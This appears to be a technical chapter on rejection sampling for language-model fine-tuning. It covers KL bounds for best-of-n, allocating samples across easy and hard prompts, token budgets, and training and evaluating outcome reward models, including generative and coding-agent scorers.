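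*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved the same bound without assuming that every completion has its own score, so the bound also covers checkers, which give many completions the same score. Mroueh also showed that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many completions and their scores vary continuously without ties. Charts that use the formula to plot reward against KL divergence therefore either match or overstate how far best-of-n drifts for a given reward. The formula does not measure the drift of a model fine-tuned on best-of-n output, because that model only approximates the best-of-n distribution.

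### When the score is only right or wrong

Keeping every completion that a checker marks correct restricts the model's distribution to correct answers without changing their relative probabilities. If the pass rate is p, each correct completion becomes 1/p times as likely, so the KL divergence from the original distribution is ln(1/p). That is 0.11 nats at a pass rate of 90 per cent, 0.69 at 50 per cent and 3.00 at 5 per cent. The divergence doesn't depend on the number of completions sampled, so drawing more gives more data from the same distribution.

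Beirami and colleagues analyse a version that keeps sampling until a completion reaches a threshold score. With a checker, this takes 1/p draws on average. The developer rarely knows p, but can still estimate the KL divergence, ln(1/p), from the number of draws. If the first success comes on draw M, an unbiased estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), so a first success on the fourth draw gives 1.83 nats. A single estimate is noisy, but the average over many repetitions approaches the true value.

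Sampling more completions per prompt improves coverage, the chance that at least one of them is correct. If each completion is correct with probability p, all n fail with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so coverage is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ.

| Pass rate | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 59% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |

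For a prompt with pass rate p, one more draw after the first k raises coverage by (1−p)ᵏp. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses this formula to divide a sampling budget between questions. A seventeenth draw adds 2.2 percentage points at a pass rate of 5 per cent, 0.9 points at 1 per cent and 0.6 points at 20 per cent. The gain is largest when p is 1/(k+1), about 6 per cent here, so an extra draw helps most on a prompt that is hard but solvable.

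Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many prompts will get at least one correct completion, because pass rates differ so much between prompts. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a set of training problems in *Reinforce-Ada*. The model solved 26.5 per cent with one draw and 81.3 per cent at least once in 256 draws. If every problem had a pass rate of 26.5 per cent, the model would have solved 99 per cent of them at least once in 16 draws. A problem with a pass rate of 1 per cent has a 92 per cent chance of being solved at least once in 256 draws, so most of the unsolved problems probably had even lower pass rates.

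### Why a fixed n favours easy prompts

When every prompt gets the same number of completions, a prompt's share of the kept data is proportional to its pass rate. For example, a dataset might have equal numbers of easy, medium and hard prompts, with pass rates of 90, 50 and 5 per cent. With 32 completions per prompt, these yield on average 28.8, 16 and 1.6 correct completions per prompt, so the hard prompts supply only 3 per cent of the kept data. Drawing 320 completions per prompt would give ten times as much data in the same proportions.

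*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this bias in MetaMathQA, a widely used public dataset that includes new solutions to the MATH training problems, produced by rejection sampling. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels contains the most problems, but MetaMathQA had no new solution for 51.1 per cent of them, and that level supplied only 10.5 per cent of all new solutions. In *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), hard prompts likewise supplied only 595 of the 7,961 completions kept from a mixed prompt set. *DART-Math* notes that the bias is weaker on GSM8K, where models solve most problems easily.

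### What an ideal kept set would contain

Statistical rejection sampling starts from an explicit target distribution q, so the kept set can be judged against it. It accepts a draw y from the reference model p₀ with probability q(y)/(M × p₀(y)), where M is the largest value of q(y)/p₀(y). On average, it accepts 1/M of the draws.

For the reward-weighted target from the first section, the acceptance probability is e^((score − maximum score)/β), and the share accepted is the average of this probability over all draws. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that share is close to β, or about one draw in ten when β is 0.1. The accepted completions then have a KL divergence of 1.30 nats and a win rate of 90 per cent, compared with 1.40 nats and 91 per cent for best-of-10, which also keeps one draw in ten. The exact method offers little advantage here, and it requires knowing the maximum score.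 It is more common in preference training, where the RSO method of Liu, Zhao and colleagues uses it.

For completions judged by a checker, *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) starts from expectation-maximisation, a method for fitting models with hidden variables that also underlies ReST-EM. Each training example contains a question x and its correct answer z, and the hidden variable is the reasoning y that leads from x to z. The aim is to maximise ln P(z|x), the log-probability that the model reaches the correct answer by any reasoning.

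The expectation step finds which reasoning y is likely given both the question x and the correct answer z. By Bayes' rule, the target is Q(y) = P(y|x) × P(z|x,y) / P(z|x), where the denominator is the pass rate. Exact rejection sampling from Q, with M = 1/P(z|x), accepts each sample with probability P(z|x,y), the chance that its reasoning ends in the correct answer. Once the reasoning is complete, the answer seldom varies, so this probability is close to 0 or 1 and matches the checker's verdict. The maximisation step is then SFT, as in ReST-EM.

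This derivation also determines how much weight each prompt should have. The objective is the average of ln p over prompts, so raising a pass rate from 5 to 10 per cent counts as much as raising one from 50 to 100. Each prompt must therefore have equal weight in training, however many correct completions it yields. Pooling all correct completions instead weights each prompt by its pass rate. At the start of training, SFT on the pooled set pushes up the average of p, for which going from 5 to 10 per cent counts only a tenth as much as going from 50 to 100.

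The bias towards easy prompts is a reasonable consequence of aiming for the highest average accuracy on the training prompts, but it is a problem for a developer who wants the model to learn to solve hard ones. Reweighting the examples corrects the proportions of easy and hard prompts, but it cannot help a hard prompt with no correct completion. If a hard prompt has only one, giving that completion a large weight makes training depend on a solution that may have been a lucky guess.

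### Capping easy prompts and sampling hard ones more

The remedy that takes the least compute is to cap the number of completions per prompt, as Singh and colleagues do with a limit of ten. In the example with 32 draws, this cap raises the hard prompts' share only from 3 to 7 per cent, because it removes surplus data without adding new solutions.

Tong and colleagues instead kept sampling each problem until it had enough correct completions. Their "Uniform" rule collected 40 for every problem. Their "Prop2Diff" rule collected them in proportion to the problem's failure rate, from at least one for each easy problem up to 192 for the hardest. Both rules capped the draws per problem because some problems are practically unsolvable for the model and others have a wrong answer key.

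The table compares these datasets with one built by sampling a fixed number of completions per problem. Each dataset contains about 590,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, all written by the same 7-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages across six mathematics benchmarks after fine-tuning.

| Model trained | Fixed n | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
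| Llama 3 8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The gain is substantial for the two weaker models and about one point for the stronger ones. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems, so they would gain more from new problems than from new solutions. On GSM8K, Prop2Diff was slightly worse than a fixed n for all four models.

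The training sets being compared are the same size, but the number of completions sampled to build them varies widely. With a limit of 2,048 completions per problem, the Uniform rule filled its quota for over 90 per cent of problems after about 5 million completions. Prop2Diff needed a limit of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million completions to do the same. To exceed 95 per cent, Tong and colleagues sampled about 150 million completions in total, which took 160 days of computing time on A100 GPUs. They suggest that stopping at 85 or 90 per cent might have worked almost as well.

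A further experiment showed that easy and hard problems need different amounts of data. In small datasets, guaranteeing one generated solution for every easy problem raised GSM8K accuracy by about eight points, but adding one solution for each hard problem to a fixed-n dataset made little difference on MATH. One correct completion per hard prompt is therefore probably not enough, and developers should plan to collect several.

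### Allocating samples by variance

Yao and colleagues' method, GVM-RAFT, divides a fixed number of draws among prompts to reduce noise in the training updates. Each prompt contributes a gradient, the direction in which its correct completions push the model's weights. If a prompt gets n draws and each is accepted with probability p, its gradient is an average over about np completions, so it is noisy when np is small. Its variance is at most G²/(np), where G is the typical size of the gradient from one accepted completion.

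Minimising the sum of these terms for a fixed total number of draws makes n proportional to G/√p. If two prompts have the same G, one with a 5 per cent pass rate gets four times as many draws as one with an 80 per cent pass rate. The easier prompt would yield 16 times as many correct completions as the harder one with equal draws, but yields only four times as many under GVM-RAFT's rule.

Applied as written, the formula would assign the most draws to prompts the model can never solve. Yao and colleagues therefore replace p under the square root with p + a/p^(b−1), where a and b are constants and b is at least 2. When b is 2, the number of draws rises as the pass rate falls to √a, then drops towards zero as the pass rate falls further.

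A developer knows neither p nor G in advance, so GVM-RAFT first draws a small batch of completions for each prompt to estimate both, then divides the main budget according to the formula. In the experiments, it repeated this every ten update steps. The baseline, RAFT++, is a version of RAFT that takes several update steps on each batch of samples. Yao and colleagues also added the allocation rule to GRPO. They report average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

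| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fixed n | With GVM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fixed n | With GVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT++ | 36.4 | 39.6 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| GRPO | 38.1 | 40.4 | 49.1 | 49.9 |

The gain is clear for the smaller model and almost absent for the larger one. On the smaller model, GVM-RAFT also reached a given accuracy in about half as many update steps as RAFT++ when both used 8 samples per prompt, and in about a quarter as many when both used 32. These step counts leave out the compute used to draw the estimation samples. The two methods also had different limits on how far a single update could raise a token's probability, which may account for some of the difference.

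*How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) gives the total variance of B draws over N prompts as (Σσ)²/B with the best split and NΣσ²/B with an equal split, where σ is the noise from one draw on a given prompt. For the easy, medium and hard prompts above, with G equal, the best split has about 30 per cent less variance than the equal split. A two- to fourfold speedup would need a much wider spread of pass rates or gradient sizes, or a cause other than allocation.

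The next table divides 96 draws among one easy, one medium and one hard prompt, again with equal G and without the penalty for unsolvable prompts.

| Rule | Draws: easy, medium, hard | Expected kept | Hard prompt's share | Chance that the hard prompt yields any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed n | 32, 32, 32 | 28.8, 16, 1.6 | 3% | 81% |
| Fixed n, keep at most 10 | 32, 32, 32 | 10, 10, 1.6 | 7% | 81% |
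| In proportion to 1/√p | 15, 19, 62 | 13.5, 9.5, 3.1 | 12% | 96% |
| In proportion to 1/p | 5, 8, 83 | 4.5, 4, 4.2 | 33% | 99% |

The last rule represents the three prompts nearly equally but keeps only about 13 completions, compared with 46 when n is fixed and there is no cap. The rule based on 1/√p keeps 26 and is a sensible compromise when a developer cannot sample more completions.

Xiong and colleagues object to estimating pass rates from a small first batch. If a prompt has a pass rate of 5 per cent, eight completions will all be wrong 66 per cent of the time. The method then estimates a pass rate of zero and drops the prompt, even though it needed more completions. Filtering prompts in advance has the same weakness. Xiong and colleagues themselves removed every prompt that the starting model failed 16 times in a row, which would remove 44 per cent of prompts with a pass rate of 5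 per cent.

An alternative is to sample until a prompt has K correct completions. If each completion is correct with probability p, this takes K/p draws on average, so the number of draws scales with 1/p without an estimate of p. In reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this method reached 46.1 per cent, compared with 45.3 per cent for GRPO with four completions per prompt, but each step took 2.2 times as long. GRPO with eight completions per prompt also reached 46.1 per cent. Sampling until a prompt has both correct and incorrect completions reached 47.6 per cent, but rejection sampling discards the incorrect ones.

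For the same reason, allocation rules for reinforcement learning don't carry over directly to rejection sampling. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study methods that learn from the contrast between correct and incorrect completions. For these methods, the variance is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the pass rate, so it is highest at 50 per cent. If the gradients are otherwise similar, their rule would give a prompt with a 5 per cent pass rate fewer than half as many draws as one with a 50 per cent pass rate, whereas GVM-RAFT's rule would give it about three times as many.

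Nguyen and colleagues use less compute to estimate pass rates. They predict each prompt's pass rate from recent results on prompts with similar text, without sampling a separate batch of completions. Prediction and allocation together added about 1 per cent to training time. A developer could combine such predictions with an allocation rule designed for rejection sampling.

### Budgeting in tokens

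Generation tends to take up most of the compute time. In Nguyen and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, sampling took about three quarters of each update step's time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 60 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one. The number of tokens generated per kept example is therefore a useful measure of compute time.

If correct and wrong completions have the same average length L, getting one correct completion at pass rate p takes L/p tokens on average. The table compares several rules at pass rates of 50 and 5 per cent, with L set to 6,000 tokens, roughly the average for mathematics in DeepSeek-R1's dataset. "Keep one" means keeping one correct completion if there is any.

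| Rule | Tokens per kept example, p = 50% | Tokens per kept example, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct completion | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| Draw 32, keep at most 10 | 19,000 | 120,000 |
| Draw 16, keep one | 96,000 | 171,000 |
| Draw 64, keep one | 384,000 | 399,000 |
| Stop at the first correct completion | 12,000 | 120,000 |

With a checker, drawing a fixed 64 completions and keeping one uses more tokens than needed, especially on easier prompts. At a pass rate of 50 per cent, stopping at the first correct completion gives the same kind of example for an average of one thirty-second of the tokens. With a learned scorer, the extra draws are useful because they raise the score of the completion the developer keeps.

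Wrong completions may also be longer than correct ones, since some run on until they reach the length limit. The average number of tokens generated per correct completion is then the average length of a correct completion plus (1−p)/p times the average length of a wrong one, where p is the pass rate. If correct completions average 6,000 tokens and wrong ones 9,000, each correct completion takes 15,000 tokens at a pass rate of 50 per cent and 177,000 at 5 per cent. Duplicates add to the number of tokens needed. For LLaMA-7B, Yuan and colleagues found only one distinct solution for every ten correct ones, so a distinct solution took about ten times as many tokens as a correct one.

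Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, half at each pass rate, and wants four correct completions from each. If every completion is 6,000 tokens long, the easier half takes 240 million tokens and the harder half 2.4 billion. The harder half uses 91 per cent of the tokens but supplies half of the 40,000 examples. Asking for only two correct completions from each hard prompt would save 1.2 billion tokens, but Tong and colleagues' results suggest that extra solutions are most useful on hard problems.

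## Training an outcome reward model

An outcome reward model (ORM) can replace a checker when prompts have no answer key, but training one requires completions that a checker has already labelled.

### When a checker is enough

If every training prompt has a known answer that a program can compare with the model's, rejection sampling doesn't need an ORM. The checker takes very little compute and makes fewer mistakes. A learned scorer could still rank the completions that the checker accepts. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *V-STaR* on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. They drew 64 completions per task and trained the next model on the correct ones, keeping at most the eight that a learned scorer ranked highest. After three rounds, they found no substantial gain from the ranking.

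An ORM is useful for problems without known answers. For example, a developer could train one on the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, then use it to select completions for a much larger set of word problems whose answers are unknown.

Many software tasks come with tests, but the tests can be poor. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests from real projects are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the bug in question. An ORM can help by ranking the completions that pass, but one trained on the results of poor tests will learn some of their errors.

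### Sampling and labelling completions

The developer samples completions as in rejection sampling, preferably from the model whose output the ORM will score. A checker then labels each completion 1 or 0. In the standard design, the developer copies this label to every token of the completion and leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss.

For the cookie problem, every token of the correct solution gets a 1. In the completion that multiplies 8 by 10 instead of 12, every token gets a 0, including the correct first step, "4 × 2 = 8 dozen". The same opening therefore appears in the training data with both labels. If seven of ten completions that begin this way reach the correct answer, 6, the prediction with the lowest loss after the opening is 0.7. An ORM trained on every token learns to estimate, at each point, how likely a completion is to reach the correct answer from there. Every token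 of a false positive also gets a 1.

Developers disagree about whether to balance correct and incorrect completions in the training data. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes sampling at a temperature of 1 and using the completions in whatever proportions resulted. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, always used equal numbers of each. Balancing keeps the rarer label from having too little influence on training, but the model's scores then reflect an even split rather than the proportion of correct completions in the original samples.

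Suppose the policy's pass rate is 10 per cent, but the developer trains the reward model on equal numbers of correct and incorrect completions. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a completion is correct, assuming half of all completions are correct. In the policy's real output, the starting odds are 1 to 9 rather than 1 to 1, so the same score means a 50 per cent chance of being correct. Adjusting for this difference keeps the scores in the same order, so the highest-scoring completion for each prompt does not change. However, a fixed threshold accepts far more wrong completions than the unadjusted scores imply.

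An experiment by Shum and colleagues fits this account fairly well. They held the amount of training data fixed, varied the ratio of successes to failures, and tested each ORM on programming work by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Max. Best-of-32 accuracy stayed between 69.4 and 71.8 per cent, but calibration error, which measures how far scores differ from success rates, rose from 0.121 with two successes per failure to 0.541 with one success per eight failures. Qwen3-Coder-Max solves about 67 per cent of the test tasks, so the two-to-one mix was also the closest to its own ratio of successes to failures.

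### The two losses

At each token t, the ORM produces a number wₜ, called a logit, and converts it into a probability pₜ = 1/(1 + e^(−wₜ)). Let r be the completion's label and T its number of tokens. The token-level loss is binary cross-entropy, averaged over the tokens:

L(token) = −(1/T) Σ [r ln pₜ + (1 − r) ln(1 − pₜ)]

The whole-sequence loss averages the logits first and makes a single prediction from the result. If w̄ is the average of the wₜ and p̄ = 1/(1 + e^(−w̄)), then:

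L(sequence) = −[r ln p̄ + (1 − r) ln(1 − p̄)]

Lambert gives both forms in *Reward Modeling* and warns that p̄ is not the average of the token probabilities. For a three-token completion with logits of 0, 1 and 3, p̄ is 0.79, while the token probabilities average 0.73.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token-level loss | Whole-sequence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | | |
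| Loss if the completion is correct | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Loss if the completion is wrong | 0.69 | 1.31 | 3.05 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

The two losses also correct mistakes differently. The token-level loss changes each logit in proportion to pₜ − r. If the completion is wrong, it lowers the third token's logit almost twice as much as the first's, because the third had a higher predicted probability. The whole-sequence loss changes all three logits equally, in proportion to p̄ − r. It trains only the average, so a high prediction at one token can offset a low one at another, and the individual token probabilities may not be meaningful on their own.

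Cobbe and colleagues trained their ORM with mean squared error, the average of (pₜ − r)², and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference. This is unsurprising, since both losses are lowest when the prediction equals the true chance of success.

### Turning token probabilities into one score

Selection needs one number per completion. In the example above, the final token gives 0.95, the average gives 0.73 and the minimum gives 0.50.

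The score for a completion is usually the model's prediction at the final token, as in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A language model processes text from left to right, so only the last prediction takes the whole completion into account. The prediction at the first token can depend on little more than the difficulty of the problem, which is the same for every candidate. Averaging over all tokens mixes in early predictions that are based on little of the completion.

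Averaging the token scores also gives credit for a good start in a solution that later goes wrong. Cobbe and colleagues show several solutions with each token coloured by its score. In one of them, the scores start high and drop after the solution gives somebody's total spending as $64, although the amounts add up to $88. An average would include the high early scores, so it would understate the mistake, which the final token's score reflects fully.

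Token scores also show roughly where the ORM's confidence dropped. They are still estimates of the final result, so a drop does not prove that the step before it was wrong.

### The first ORM

Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on GSM8K for two epochs, or passes through the training set. They stopped early because further training made the generator overconfident and its solutions less varied, which would have left the ORM with less to learn from. The accuracy of a single answer kept rising with more training, but the chance of finding at least one correct solution in 100 tries peaked within the first few epochs and then fell.

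They then drew 100 completions for each training problem at a temperature of 0.7, about 750,000 in all, and trained the ORM on them for one epoch. The ORM started as a separate copy of the generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. They also kept training the ORM to predict the next token of solutions, which made its scores more accurate.

An ORM that predicts at every token eventually outperformed one that predicts only at the end. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting at every token encourages the ORM to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising correct final answers. The advantage may come mostly from reduced overfitting. When they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the single-prediction version performed about as well.

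A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 generator, with an ORM of the same size choosing among 100 completions, slightly outperformed a fine-tuned GPT-3 model about 30 times larger (175 billion parameters) that answered once. But generating 100 completions with the small model takes over three times as much compute as generating one with the large model, even before scoring, because compute per token grows roughly with the number of parameters. The ORM brought no benefit when there were few training problems.

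Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and the ORM separately. A large generator with a small ORM did much better than a small generator with a large ORM. They infer that the ORM may often rely on coarse signs of a bad solution from that particular generator, without checking the solution thoroughly. If so, an ORM may fail when the generator changes, and later work on software agents found such failures.

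With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose until the ORM had about 400 completions to choose from, then began to fall. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM scores very highly. Taking a majority vote among the top-ranked completions' final answers reduced reliance on any single score. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 completions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. A developer making training data could apply the same vote and keep only completions that agree with the winning answer.

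Later work simplified the training method but kept its basic approach. *Let's Verify Step by Step* drops the next-token objective and dropout, trains for one epoch, and reports that most other settings have little effect within a reasonable range. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) still trains the model to predict the solution's outcome label at every token.

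### Using the completions that rejection sampling discards

A round of rejection sampling produces ORM training data as a by-product. If a prompt has a pass rate of 5 per cent and the developer draws 32 completions, about 30 of them are wrong. The developer leaves these out of the SFT dataset, but has already generated and labelled them, and training an ORM requires wrong examples.

To train V-STaR, Hosseini and colleagues drew 16 completions per problem from the current generator in each of three rounds. They added the correct completions to the generator's training data and all completions, right and wrong, to the scorer's. The mistakes become harder to spot as the generator improves, so the scorer trains on more demanding examples in later rounds. Three rounds of 16 gave better results than one round of 48. On MBPP, a fourth round added only 0.3 percentage points.

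With Llama 2 and Code Llama models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, V-STaR scored 6 to 17 percentage points higher than earlier methods in mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher in programming. Part of this gain comes from extra computation, because V-STaR chose the best of 64 completions while the methods without a scorer gave one answer. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, is a fairer comparison because it also uses many completions. On GSM8K, V-STaR was far better than majority voting with up to 64 completions, and its lead shrank slightly with more.

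V-STaR's scorer learns from pairs of correct and incorrect completions, so it is not strictly an ORM. Hosseini and colleagues trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better completion in each pair relative to the worse one. They also trained an ORM on the same data. For both scorers, they trained only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the network. On GSM8K, the ORM benefited little from candidates beyond the first four. Cobbe and colleagues' ORM kept improving up to 400 candidates, so the weak result may reflect V-STaR's setup more than ORMs in general.

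The same data could train an ordinary ORM, since it is already labeled. The main risk is that the data is outdated, because completions from the first round show the mistakes of an earlier version of the model. The developer should therefore include recent completions.

### ORMs that write a check before the verdict

The ORMs described so far are discriminative, meaning they read a completion and output a number. A generative ORM instead generates its judgment as text. In the simplest version, which Zhang and colleagues call GenRM, the developer appends the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and trains the model to output the right word. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". GenRM performed about as well as a discriminative ORM, or slightly better.

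The larger gain came from having the model write out a check of the solution before judging it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find the percentage of the time she spent editing. The solution divides 90 by 7.5 to get 12 per cent, mixing minutes with hours. A discriminative ORM scored it 0.84. The generative ORM's check corrected the editing time to 1.5 hours, which gives 20 per cent, and the ORM scored the solution 0.25.

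Training such a model requires written checks, and outcome labels do not supply them. The standard solution is another round of rejection sampling, this time on the checks:

1. A language model writes several checks of each completion, each ending in "Yes" or "No".
2. The developer keeps the checks whose verdict matches the completion's known label.
3. The ORM learns to write the kept checks by ordinary SFT.

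This filter is weak by itself, because a check with worthless reasoning still has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the correct verdict. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the model writing the checks a correct reference solution for comparison. They removed that solution from the prompt before training so that the ORM would not depend on it. Using reference solutions improved the ORM considerably, and so did training on several checks per completion. The researchers suspect that errors in individual checks partly cancel out when there are several.

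At scoring time, the ORM generates a written check of the answer, and the developer reads the probabilities of the two possible verdicts, "Yes" and "No". *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)] as the score, which ignores any probability on other words. With 0.60 on "Yes" and 0.20 on "No", the score is 0.75. Any single check can be wrong, so the developer samples several and averages their scores. Three checks with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.6.

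Zhang and colleagues averaged 32 checks per completion. On GSM8K, using the ORM to select among completions from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro raised accuracy from 73 to 93.4 per cent. Although the ORM was trained only on grade-school problems, it also raised accuracy on the harder MATH competition problems from 28 to 44.6 per cent. With five candidates, it matched a discriminative ORM that had 32. Its lead over the discriminative ORM was smaller on other mathematics tests, from 0.5 points on elementary questions to 3.5 on abstract algebra.

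Those comparisons count candidate solutions but not the computation used to check them. If each check is as long as the completion it judges, 32 checks generate 32 times as many tokens as the completion. A discriminative ORM processes the completion once and generates no tokens. For a dataset of several hundred thousand examples, a developer might score everything with a discriminative ORM and use written checks only for the top few completions per prompt.

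The advantage seems to extend beyond mathematics. Lee and colleagues trained discriminative and generative ORMs on the same 14 subjects, including law and other fields far from mathematics, and the generative ORM gave the most consistent gains.

### ORMs for software agents

Much recent work is on coding agents, which are models that edit files, run commands and read the results until they mark the task as finished. An agent's completion is the record of its whole session, often called a trajectory, and can be tens of thousands of tokens long.

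Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM, a model with 30 billion parameters of which 3 billion are active at a time, to output "Yes" or "No" after reading such a record. The labels came from running each task's tests. To evaluate SWE-RM, they had it choose among 32 attempts at each of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The table compares it with an earlier ORM from the SWE-Gym project. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

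| Agent's model | One attempt | Best of 32, SWE-Gym ORM | Best of 32, SWE-RM | AUC, SWE-Gym ORM | AUC, SWE-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 51.6% | 51.2% | 62.0% | 0.776 | 0.783 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | 67.0% | 65.4% | 74.6% | 0.752 | 0.768 |

Selecting attempts with SWE-RM gains 8 to 10 percentage points over taking a single attempt, while the earlier ORM gives no improvement despite having almost the same AUC. AUC compares attempts across all 500 tasks, so an ORM can raise it by giving higher scores to attempts at easy tasks. But selection depends only on how the ORM ranks attempts at the same task, and a single failed attempt that outscores the correct ones will be selected.

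The length of record an ORM can read also matters. Shum and colleagues note that earlier ORMs of this kind could mostly read about 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5 per cent of the attempts fit within that limit. When they limited SWE-RM to the same length, best-of-32 accuracy on Qwen3-Coder-Max was 67.4 per cent, barely above the accuracy of a single attempt. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it was 74.4 per cent.

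ORMs trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes selected worse attempts as the number of candidates grew. Selection improved with more training data up to about 25,000 attempts and changed little after that, although calibration and the separation between good and bad attempts continued to improve up to 100,000.

In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a generative ORM for the same kind of work. GPT-5.5 first compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and explained what made the difference. Hu and Chong fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 10,000 of these explanations, then used reinforcement learning on the remaining attempts, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Accuracy on new tasks rose from 57 per cent for the original model to 66 per cent after fine-tuning and 78 per cent after reinforcement learning.

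Because 66 per cent of the test attempts were successful, a program that always answered "success" would have matched the fine-tuned model.

| Source of tasks | Always "success" | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 68% | 52% | 62% |
| SWE-rebench | 65% | 71% | 78% |
| SWE-smith | 66% | 66% | 82% |
| All | 66% | 66% | 78% |

The final model is clearly useful on two of the three sources, but on R2E-Gym it does worse than always giving the same answer. It detects 64 per cent of the failures in the whole test set. Filtering training data with it would raise the share of successful attempts from 66 to 82 per cent, so nearly one in five of the remaining examples would still be failures.

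Test results are only a stand-in for useful work. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied sessions between people and a coding agent. Its main label was code survival, the fraction of the agent's code that remained in the final merged version. An ORM trained only on benchmark tasks predicted survival with an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

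Adding survival labels to the training data improved the ORM but left it unreliable. When it chose among four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it beat random choice by 7.0 percentage points, but with attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 it was 8.1 points worse than random. Only 4 per cent of the sessions' segments had survival labels, so Wang and colleagues also trained the model to predict 24 features of each segment, such as insufficient testing or a misunderstood request, using labels from another language model. This version beat random choice with both agents, by 3.9 and 2.6 points, though it is no longer a pure ORM because it is trained on more than outcomes.

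Wang and colleagues also tested whether their scorer could select data for SFT, the use closest to rejection sampling. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on three sets of real sessions of equal size and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.6% |
| Random selection | 46.2% |
| Highest scores | 47.8% |
| All code survived | 50.4% |

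Selection by score beat random selection by eight tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. Selection by the actual outcome beat random by 21 tasks, so real outcomes are the better filter when they are available.

### Checking an ORM before using it

The developer should first check the ORM's accuracy on held-out prompts and compare it with the accuracy of always giving the more common label. The developer should set aside whole prompts instead of individual completions, as Hu and Chong did when they reserved 20 per cent of their tasks. Otherwise the ORM can memorize the right answer from other completions for the same prompt.

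The test completions should come from the current policy. According to Liu and colleagues, most reward models can perform much worse when the subject, difficulty or even format of the reasoning changes. If the developer plans to use the ORM on prompts without reference answers, human grades on a few hundred completions for those prompts test it more directly than accuracy on the original dataset.

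The developer next checks the model's calibration. About 90 per cent of completions that score near 0.9 should be correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, the developer groups completions by score and finds the gap between the average score and the share correct in each group. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 100 completions score about 0.9 and 60 are correct, while another 100 score about 0.2 and 20 are correct. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.15.

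Best-of-n selection can work with a poorly calibrated ORM, but thresholds and rankings across prompts need good calibration. Shum and colleagues compared two ORMs that improved best-of-n selection by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, although one had three times the calibration error of the other and a clearly lower AUC. When they used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, training progressed smoothly with the better-calibrated ORM and collapsed with the other.

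Even an ORM that passes both checks can be useless for selection. For example, if two prompts have pass rates of 90 and 10 per cent, an ORM that scores every completion with its prompt's pass rate has 90 per cent accuracy, an AUC of 0.90 and perfect calibration. But it gives all completions for a prompt the same score, so its choice among them is random.

The developer therefore has to measure selection accuracy directly, at the number of completions per prompt, n, that the real run will use. Drawing n completions and picking the best gives a noisy result unless the developer repeats it many times. Hosseini and colleagues derived a formula that averages over every possible set of n from a larger pool of N completions. With the pool sorted from highest to lowest score, and aᵢ equal to 1 if completion i is correct and 0 otherwise:

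best-of-n accuracy = Σ C(N − i, n − 1) aᵢ / C(N, n)

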